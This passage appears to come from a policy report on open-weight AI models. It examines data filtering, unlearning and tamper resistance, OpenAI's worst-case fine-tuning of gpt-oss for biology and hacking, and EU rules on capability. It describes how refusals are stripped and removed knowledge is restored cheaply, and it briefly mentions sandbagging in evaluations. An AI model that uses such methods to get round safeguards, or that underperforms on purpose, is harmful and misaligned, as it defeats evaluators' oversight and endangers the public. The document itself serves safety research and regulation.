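A model can use knowledge it has never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did well when they were given the summary containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the summaries, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the summaries.

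How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could also find it without the model. That is reassuring when the answer is a single sentence in a paper, but less so when the task means finding and combining material from many papers. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subjects better than non-experts do, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still make a model with a search tool less dangerous. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

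Filtering training data also seems to work better against some abilities than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. A model can produce toxic text without specialized knowledge. In the researchers' tests, models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

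Skills such as coding are harder to remove. Attackers and defenders of computer systems use much of the same knowledge, and both use ordinary programming. A developer could filter out descriptions of particular attacks, but removing the underlying skill might require removing much of what makes the model useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. Success also depends on how the developer filters, and one attempt was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

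Results for biological sequence models are less encouraging than those for language models. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. Within 50 steps of fine-tuning, the model predicted sequences from a new species in the same genus as the training species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from pre-training. That took 0.72 hours on one high-end chip, or about $3 at $4.50 an hour.

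The knowledge was harder to restore across larger evolutionary distances. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the genus's sequences by only about 20% in one viral family. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Evo 2 contained some of the relevant information before any fine-tuning. Its ordinary output was almost no use for predicting the effects of mutations in these viruses, but a simple readout of its internal activity predicted them about as well as a model trained without such filtering. Neither did very well. The correlation with laboratory measurements was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. Wei and colleagues say their findings don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat, and they tested only this one filtered model.

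The results probably differ because related viruses have similar genomes, so a model can work out a lot about one from the others. Deeb and Roger used dates because nobody can work out one date from the rest. Filtering probably works best on isolated facts like these. If a model can infer the missing data from what remains, the developer would have to remove a much larger area of knowledge.

### Absence as a price

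A regulator could treat a capability as absent if restoring it costs more than a stated amount. This test avoids having to prove that no trace of the capability remains in the weights, and it lets regulators compare safeguards. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $150 at $4.50 per chip-hour. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates about $200. At the same speed, 300 steps, enough to defeat many tamper-resistant methods, would cost about $5.

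Filtering is therefore far more durable than the other methods, but attacking it still takes little computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data will be harder to get than computing. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But if the first person to pay for the data shares it or the retrained model, others don't have to pay again.

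Costs may be higher for larger models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. If the number of steps stayed the same and the cost per step grew in proportion to the number of parameters, $200 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model would become about $29,000 for a trillion-parameter one. But larger models may need fewer steps. The Effective Altruism Forum essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size, so nobody can yet predict the cost for a large model from tests on a small one.

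A single price also doesn't show how much of the ability returns if someone spends less. Suppose M's developer had made three versions, each scoring 12 on release. The scores below are invented, except those for refusal training, which are M's scores from the original example.

| Spent on restoring the ability | M with refusal training | M after unlearning | M trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
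| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| $10 | 41 | 35 | 12 |
| $1,000 | 58 | 57 | 30 |
| $1 million | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Only the filtered version passes under a rule that allows for $1,000 of tampering and applies a five-point margin to the threshold of 60. All three fail if the rule allows for $1 million. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing tamper resistance, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number. That number is useful for comparing defences, but a regulator would still need the separate scores, because two models with the same number could cross the threshold at very different costs.

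The cost of a successful attack is only an upper bound on the unlocking cost, just as a test score is only a lower bound on capability. A developer can't establish a minimum cost by listing failed attacks, particularly if it chose them itself. The estimate has to be based on the cheapest method that capable outsiders can find, including methods that use documents or work without fine-tuning.

Enough training undoes any safeguard, but it would also give a capability to a model that never had it. If we conclude from this that no capability is ever really absent, we return to the triviality problem.

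A more useful test is to compare M with a similar model that never learned the material. If teaching it to M takes about as much training as teaching it to the other model, then M's earlier training gives an attacker no advantage, and we can reasonably call the capability absent. Unlearning fails this test in Rathi and Radford's experiment, because the unlearned model regained its medical knowledge with one-thirteenth of the text needed by the model that had never seen the medical words. Filtering passes if it removes everything relevant from the training data.

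A capability can be absent in this sense and still be cheap to add, as the $3 of fine-tuning on Evo 2 suggests. A regulator can check whether the developer removed a capability by comparing the model with one that was never taught it. To judge whether the release is safe, the regulator also has to compare the dollar cost of adding the capability with what likely attackers could afford.

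## What does a worst-case test of an open-weight release show?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous somebody else could make it. Much as the testers do with Model M, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, trained it further on dangerous subjects, and measured how much more it could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which covers only the released version.

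The experiment also applied a company rule, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model as released was below High in all three categories. The experiment tested whether fine-tuning could raise it to High in the first two. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune it for self-improvement, because they thought it was far from High and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

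### The attacker and the training

OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss itself.

That budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. The training run for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions and the one OpenAI fine-tuned, took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips. At the $4.50 per chip-hour used earlier, the run cost about $9.5 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A seven-figure budget would therefore pay for between a tenth of the original run and all of it. This attacker belongs in the $1 million row of Model M's table.

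The seven-figure budget is the imagined attacker's, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount on the test. Wallace and colleagues don't give the cost of their training, and OpenAI lists cost estimates as follow-up work. The results therefore can't be put in a table like M's, with a price beside each score.

The biology threshold concerns novices, but a novice can download a model that experts have trained. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they think this helps them estimate an upper limit on what a novice could gain.

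The training had two parts. The first cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while maintaining the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA. The second tried to make the model as capable as possible in one field. For biology, the model practised using a web browser, answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 exercises from hacking competitions, with a browser and standard tools. OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods for both and did not release the resulting models.

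### What the model could do afterwards

OpenAI ran four of its own biology tests and compared the scores with those of human experts and of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
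| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a high-scoring expert | Between the two | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory instructions | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished instructions | 36.4% for a high-scoring expert | Below | Lower |

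The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. With refusals removed and further training, it passed the expert score. On the two tests of finding errors, it remained below the experts even though OpenAI had added training data aimed at that skill. (The model card puts o3 first on the multiple-choice test as well, but it reports on the release version of gpt-oss, while Wallace and colleagues used a near-final one.)

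SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. It also averaged 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading Chinese open-weight model, when both had a browser.

Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. On the professional-level competition exercises, which OpenAI had kept out of the training data, the improvement was small enough to be noise, and the model scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a complete attack. No model completed any of them unaided. The model card says models still failed when given hints, but Wallace and colleagues imply that some succeeded.

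They tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, and none added more than four points. They also estimated what a patient attacker could get by trying again and again, using a version of the pass@k formula that allows for a model repeating its mistakes:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ

If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts, and if it is lower, retries help less. For example, if *p*, the chance of success on one attempt, is 10% and α is 0.5, then 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, and the chance of at least one success is about 65% instead of nearly 100%. With values fitted to gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per exercise. They think that many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably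 deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

### Where the improvement came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. In this report's terms, much of the improvement was a suppressed capability, and some of the rest came from information the model could look up. Neither helped with hacking. The model hadn't been refusing the exercises, and it didn't try to browse in 74% of them. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

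Most of the model's failures on hacking tasks came from general weaknesses. It wasted time on slow programs, made mistakes with its tools, and abandoned working approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, so it isn't surprising that a few hundred more exercises changed little.

This suggests that for gpt-oss, a much simpler test that only removed the refusals and provided a browser would have found most of the danger in biology. Making that the rule for all models would be risky, though. The Qwen model in *s1* more than doubled its score on competition mathematics after fine-tuning on a thousand examples, probably because it had had less training in reasoning before release. A developer that stops post-training early could leave much more capability for others to bring out, and a test that only removed refusals would miss it.

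OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. To see whether this had reduced the model's biology ability, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount of biology data. gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on biology. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so the result is not strong evidence against the filtering described in *Deep Ignorance*.

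Wallace and colleagues suggest instead that if the missing data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. They acknowledge as a limitation that further pre-training, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, could raise the scores beyond what reinforcement learning achieved. The last row of M's table covers this kind of training, on a large specialist corpus.

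### From "below o3" to "below High"

OpenAI's argument in biology is roughly that o3 is below High and fine-tuned gpt-oss is weaker overall than o3, so gpt-oss is also below High. The comparison is fair to the extent that OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals. If anything, it favours gpt-oss, which also had special training in biology. Since gpt-oss still fell short of o3 with that advantage, it is probably the weaker model.

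But o3 was close to the High threshold, according to METR (2025), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and that reviewed the experiment's methods. The model had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

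Much therefore seems to depend on a single test, ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions about laboratory mistakes. METR asked OpenAI to check it, and an earlier version turned out to have overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. Another outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that nothing else measured the same skill, but it added TroubleshootingBench, a similar test whose questions can't be found online.

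The more serious problem is that outsiders don't know what score would have counted as High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat, and marked the request as urgent. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, considering test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

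Without those figures, nobody outside the company can say how large a safety margin gpt-oss had. If the rule is that M fails at 60, anyone can see that 58 is close. A model rated "below High" could be just under the threshold or far below it. These two cases would call for different release decisions, because a release can't be undone and elicitation keeps improving afterwards.

The conclusion is safer for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged o3 well below High, fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly worse than o3, and every model failed the simulated attacks when working alone. The margin looks wide enough that some error would not change the conclusion, at least for 2025 methods.

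### What the reviewers could and couldn't check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) for comments, and they made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The changes included new training data for finding laboratory errors, a clearer account of the assumed attacker, and separate figures for questions the model refused and questions it got wrong.

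METR made 17 of the recommendations. It counts eight that OpenAI carried out, but notes that OpenAI counted nine. METR considers five of its six urgent requests met and the sixth, about criteria for High, only partly met.

METR reviewed the method on paper, using a draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial in which OpenAI had fine-tuned o4-mini. It did not evaluate gpt-oss as a whole or consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the published study and the confidential draft.

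The agreed scope also left out groups with more than the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed, though such groups matter a lot for open weights. METR was not asked whether one could make gpt-oss dangerous, deliberately or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights.

An attacker can also combine models. One recommendation was to estimate what someone could do by using a strong closed model for every question it would answer and an open model for the rest. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless stand-in questions, so the combination would have revealed little. That is a good reason not to run the calculation on those tests, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with both models. In an actual project, a closed model might help with most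 of the steps, and the open model would only have to be good enough for the few the closed one refused.

Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. It had plenty of exercises in breaking codes but none in finding unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was also simple, and other researchers have improved hacking scores by having several models divide up the work. But few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods or its knowledge of the model. A typical criminal group in August 2025 would probably have got less out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, though the best-funded groups might have got more.

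### Compared with other open models

OpenAI also made an argument about marginal risk, comparing gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but usually by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and it had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench. The released version, without a browser, had at least one open rival at or near its level on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not greatly advance them.

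OpenAI's researchers lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival models too, so they compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with rivals that were more or less as their developers had left them, using special prompts to get round the rivals' refusals. This probably makes the rivals look weaker than they are and so exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss adds, which makes OpenAI's conclusion cautious, if anything. But the test also doesn't show how dangerous the three rivals could become. If similar training had taken Kimi K2 over the High threshold, the comparison would still have counted in favour of releasing gpt-oss.

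The result also depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek. The Qwen and Kimi models came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. A few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked like more of an advance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach High without any one of them looking like a large advance. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

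### Whether o3 is still a useful yardstick

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but being weaker than o3 will remain some evidence that a model is below High as long as the meaning of High doesn't change. The evidence about gpt-oss itself has weakened, because people have had more than a year to find better ways of training it. This probably matters little in practice, now that Kimi K3 and other much stronger open models are available.

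The comparison with o3 is less useful for new models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, open models would have caught up with o3 between October 2025 and April 2026. A developer whose model is better than o3 can't use OpenAI's argument, though the model may still be below the High threshold. The developer would have to measure the distance to that threshold directly, and would need either the criteria OpenAI hasn't published or criteria of its own.

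Replacing o3 with the latest closed model wouldn't help, because the argument requires a comparison model known to be below the threshold. OpenAI's most capable products stopped meeting that condition in biology when the company treated ChatGPT agent as High. An open model weaker than a High model could easily be High as well. Comparing the two might help estimate marginal risk, but even that is complicated, because someone who gets slightly worse help from a downloaded model may still be better off than someone who has to get past a closed model's monitoring.

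Wallace and colleagues didn't expect the reassurance to last. They wrote that if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would need new ways to release them safely.

### What other developers have tested

OpenAI's experiment seems to have been very unusual. Casper and colleagues report that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests under tampering, and that gpt-oss was the only model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained at the time that when Meta or DeepSeek released a new open model, they showed no sign of having considered what malicious fine-tuning could do to it.

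Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, so it doesn't cover how those companies tested these models. A developer may test more than it reports, but a regulator can't give credit for a test it hasn't seen. A model card that gives only the refusal rate and the released version's score provides the equivalent of the 12 in M's table.

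At least one Chinese developer appears to accept the principle. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote the Tse et al. framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework calls for test results to trigger concern at a lower level for open models than for closed ones, but acknowledges that no one has yet worked out risk thresholds specifically for open weights. It is a commitment in principle and doesn't establish how Z.ai tests any particular GLM model.

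OpenAI says tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The words "reasonable" and "feasibly" leave the developer to decide which modifications count. OpenAI counted those possible on a seven-figure training budget but excluded major retraining by a better-funded company. Another developer could accept the same principle, test its model only with the refusals removed, and consider the test complete.

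### Releasing in stages

Developers can also learn what outsiders will do with a model by giving them limited access first. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as starting with a small group of testers or letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. The developer would see which uses it had failed to anticipate, and could still change the safeguards or cancel the open release.

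The fine-tuning service is the most relevant of these for latent capability because it lets many people try to improve the model while the developer watches. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it this way would usually leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse. They argue that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This seems too optimistic, because anyone who knows the weights will be public in two months can wait and do the work in private. A staged release is probably better for finding accidents, such as ordinary fine-tuning that happens to weaken refusals, than for finding out what a careful attacker could achieve.

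More technical forms of partial release are further from practical use. For example, a developer could publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server, but this slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

### Tests by outsiders

Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat a worst-case test. This is an advantage of open models for oversight, although it comes too late to stop the release. The UK AI Security Institute considers it useful to test open-weight systems in the ordinary way, by sending questions and reading the answers, but thinks this cannot cover the risks of modifying them. It favours giving auditors full access to the model so they can estimate the worst case more rigorously.

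A statement that outsiders have evaluated a model can refer to very different kinds of work. Even within the gpt-oss study, the models were tested in different conditions:

| Who | Model | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | As released, with refusals removed, and after fine-tuning for biology or hacking |
| OpenAI | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Not fine-tuned; prompts used to get round refusals |
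| SecureBio | gpt-oss | Before and after fine-tuning |
| SecureBio | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not fine-tuned; with and without a browser |
| METR | None | Reviewed OpenAI's methods and results |

SecureBio's work is the closest to an independent worst-case test, because SecureBio used its own questions to test the altered model and had people probe it by hand. But OpenAI had altered the model, so SecureBio would not have found any better training method that OpenAI had overlooked.

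An independent team would have to do its own fine-tuning, which takes specialists, hazardous data and perhaps a large computing budget. Governments are the obvious candidates to pay for this, but the White House's voluntary programme still leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

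## What do current AI rules count as a model's capability?

A rule that regulates AI models by capability must choose one of a model's scores or measure something else. Most current rules first use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models to regulate. Capability is assessed only after that, often under test conditions the developer chooses.

To apply these rules to M, suppose also that training it took 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and that it uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token. At $4.50 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the training would cost about $94 million, close to the $100 million assumed earlier.

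| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Which of M's scores matter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, classification of models | In force | None directly; M's training computing puts it in the stricter class |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | 41, probably 58, and 70 if the developer plans for well-funded attackers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 41 and probably 58 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Potentially all four, but only for models larger than M |
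| California SB 53 | In force | Whichever the developer's own policy uses, but only for models larger than M |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| China's standard for generative AI services | In force | Roughly the 12 |

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for those "with systemic risk". A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts M in the systemic-risk class.

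The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these provisions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In its view, the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" changes as the most advanced models improve. M's threshold of 60 is fixed, since a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear. Under the European test, a model as capable as M might fall outside the stricter class if its developer released it a few years from now.

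Training compute has practical advantages as a test. Developers plan how much they will use, so they can often tell before training starts that a model will cross the threshold, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. The test also isn't affected by under-elicitation, because refusal training, deliberate underperformance by the model and badly written test prompts don't lower the compute figure.

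But compute measures the resources used to train a model, and the European Commission accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for the model's capabilities. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* makes the common objection that an efficient model below the compute threshold could have more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. Techniques applied after training make compute an even less reliable proxy. Davidson and colleagues estimated that many of them improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. With such a technique, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, but its official compute total would hardly change.

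OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has the most thorough published worst-case test of any open-weight model, but it was probably not in the class for which European law requires such testing. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours. A chip of that type performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format generally used for training, so the run took at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and probably less than half of that. The total was probably still below the 10²⁵ line after adding other computing that the Commission counts, such as generating unpublished training data. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, is above the line at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate that Digital Magazin reports.

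The European Commission wants developers to count the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating training data that isn't publicly available. When a model is distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's outputs, developers may leave out the computing used to train the stronger model. The distilled model can therefore gain abilities that took a great deal of computing to create, while its own total remains small.

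The Commission can also decide to place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the stricter class. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the number of users, and the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The adaptability criterion is the closest the classification rules come to counting a learnable capability. The Act doesn't specify how much weight it should have, and nearly every large language model can learn new tasks to some extent.

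### Safeguards and the stricter class

A developer whose model crosses the compute line can ask the Commission to leave the model out of the stricter class. One way is to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark scores, the amount of training data and the tools it is expected to use. The developer must provide evidence that clearly calls the presumption into question.

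The developer can instead accept that the model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it poses no systemic risk. But in paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the European Commission holds that existing or planned safeguards are not suitable grounds for taking a model out of the class. They may help the developer meet its duties once the model is in the class, but the risk still exists and has to be managed. M's developer therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by pointing out that M refuses hazardous questions and scores only 12.

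The rules are less clear when the safeguard is data filtering. A model that was never trained on texts about biological weapons may really lack the ability, so filtering could affect capability itself. But the EU's Code of Practice lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation, so an official could treat it as one more safeguard that doesn't affect classification. Under the guidelines, however, developers can describe how they selected their data when they argue that a model isn't among the most advanced. In practice this may rarely matter, because whether a model is among the most advanced depends on its general ability, which filtering out one dangerous subject barely changes.

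Classification matters particularly to open-weight developers because a model with systemic risk gets none of the exemptions for free and open-source models, as the European Commission also states in its answers to common questions. Otherwise, developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence generally don't have to prepare technical documents for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Releasing the weights isn't always enough to qualify for the exemptions, because under the guidelines a licence isn't free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users.

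The Act grants the exemptions because open models help research and are already transparent. That makes sense for the paperwork, since anyone can inspect the weights. The Act doesn't use this reasoning to waive risk assessment, and doing so wouldn't make sense, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reduce its latent capabilities.

Elsewhere in the same Act, a system with a harmful capability can be legal because of its safeguards. An amending regulation that became applicable on 27 July 2026 bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans putting systems on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Companies have until 2 December to comply. The ban applies to AI systems, which are products built around models, so it doesn't settle what the developer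 of a downloadable model must do about safeguards that users can remove. The other changes Mondaq describes mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and don't affect how models are classified.

### Who answers for a modified model

The Act treats a model's developer as its provider, the party with the legal duties. The European Commission considers someone else who downloads and modifies the model to be the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

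A common approximation gives the computing needed for training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose someone fine-tunes M on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore filtered knowledge. The fine-tuning takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training M took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one third of that is 10²⁵ FLOP, about 110,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning. At the chip speed and price assumed for M, the fine-tuning would cost about $280 in computing, and one third of M's training compute would cost about $31 million. The person would have to train M on about 33 trillion tokens to use that much compute.

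Even training on the specialist corpus that took M to 70 would fall far short of the indicative test's compute threshold. A million dollars buys about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the compute used to train M originally. Someone could therefore raise M from 12 to 70, ten points above the invented danger threshold, and publish the result without becoming a provider under the indicative test.

The same is true of real models. The fine-tuning in *s1* that improved a Qwen model's mathematics so much took about 7 chip-hours, or at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Qwen reported training its 32-billion-parameter model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One third of that is more than 40,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning.

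If people who modify a model don't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. M's specialist training would still fall short, at about a tenth of that.

The European Commission says it made the test relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more computing in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify small and large models differently. It also says that few modifications may reach the limit at present and describes the test as primarily forward-looking. The test is a reasonable way to decide when someone has in effect built a new model and should document its training data, but it is a poor guide to when a model has become more dangerous, because changing a model's refusals or the facts it only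 partly knows takes so little computing.

The one-third threshold in the guidelines is only "indicative". The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and removing refusals might well do so. The European Commission's published answers are less flexible. They say that people become providers "specifically when" they exceed the threshold, which the Commission presents as set high to spare most developers who build on existing models. A company relying on those answers would not expect a $280 fine-tune to bring any duties.

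The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, and should include them in its own risk assessment. If so, M's developer has to consider the $10 and $1,000 changes, and perhaps the million-dollar one too. But the guidelines don't state this as a rule, and "reasonably foresee" could exclude many changes that cost very little.

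The Commission also considers who made a change when deciding whether a model is still the same model. It treats everything the original developer does after the start of pre-training, including later fine-tuning, as part of one model's lifecycle. Different rules apply if someone else does identical training. This is a workable legal convention of the kind Harding and Sharadin thought evaluators would have to adopt, though it would be a strange theory of identity.

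### What the Code of Practice tells developers to test

Once a model is in the stricter class, its actual abilities matter under the law. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed requirements. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta, a major open-weight developer, announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they meet the same legal duties, and the Commission expects to ask them for more information.

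In assessing risk, the Code generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The score of 41 is therefore one of M's scores under the Code, even though the developer never intended to release a version without refusals. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and the way a developer releases a model as possible sources of risk.

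Appendix 3 of the Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning the model, improving prompts, adding tools or allowing more computation. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to work. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days in most cases.

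For M, this means counting the 58 if the scenario includes an attacker who can spend $1,000 and find the right thousand examples. The 70 counts if the scenario includes someone with a million dollars, and developers write the scenarios themselves. The Code is more specific about people who steal weights. Developers protecting unreleased models must consider, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The Code gives no such profile for people who alter a model after downloading it. If the same budget applied to them, they could afford M's specialist training.

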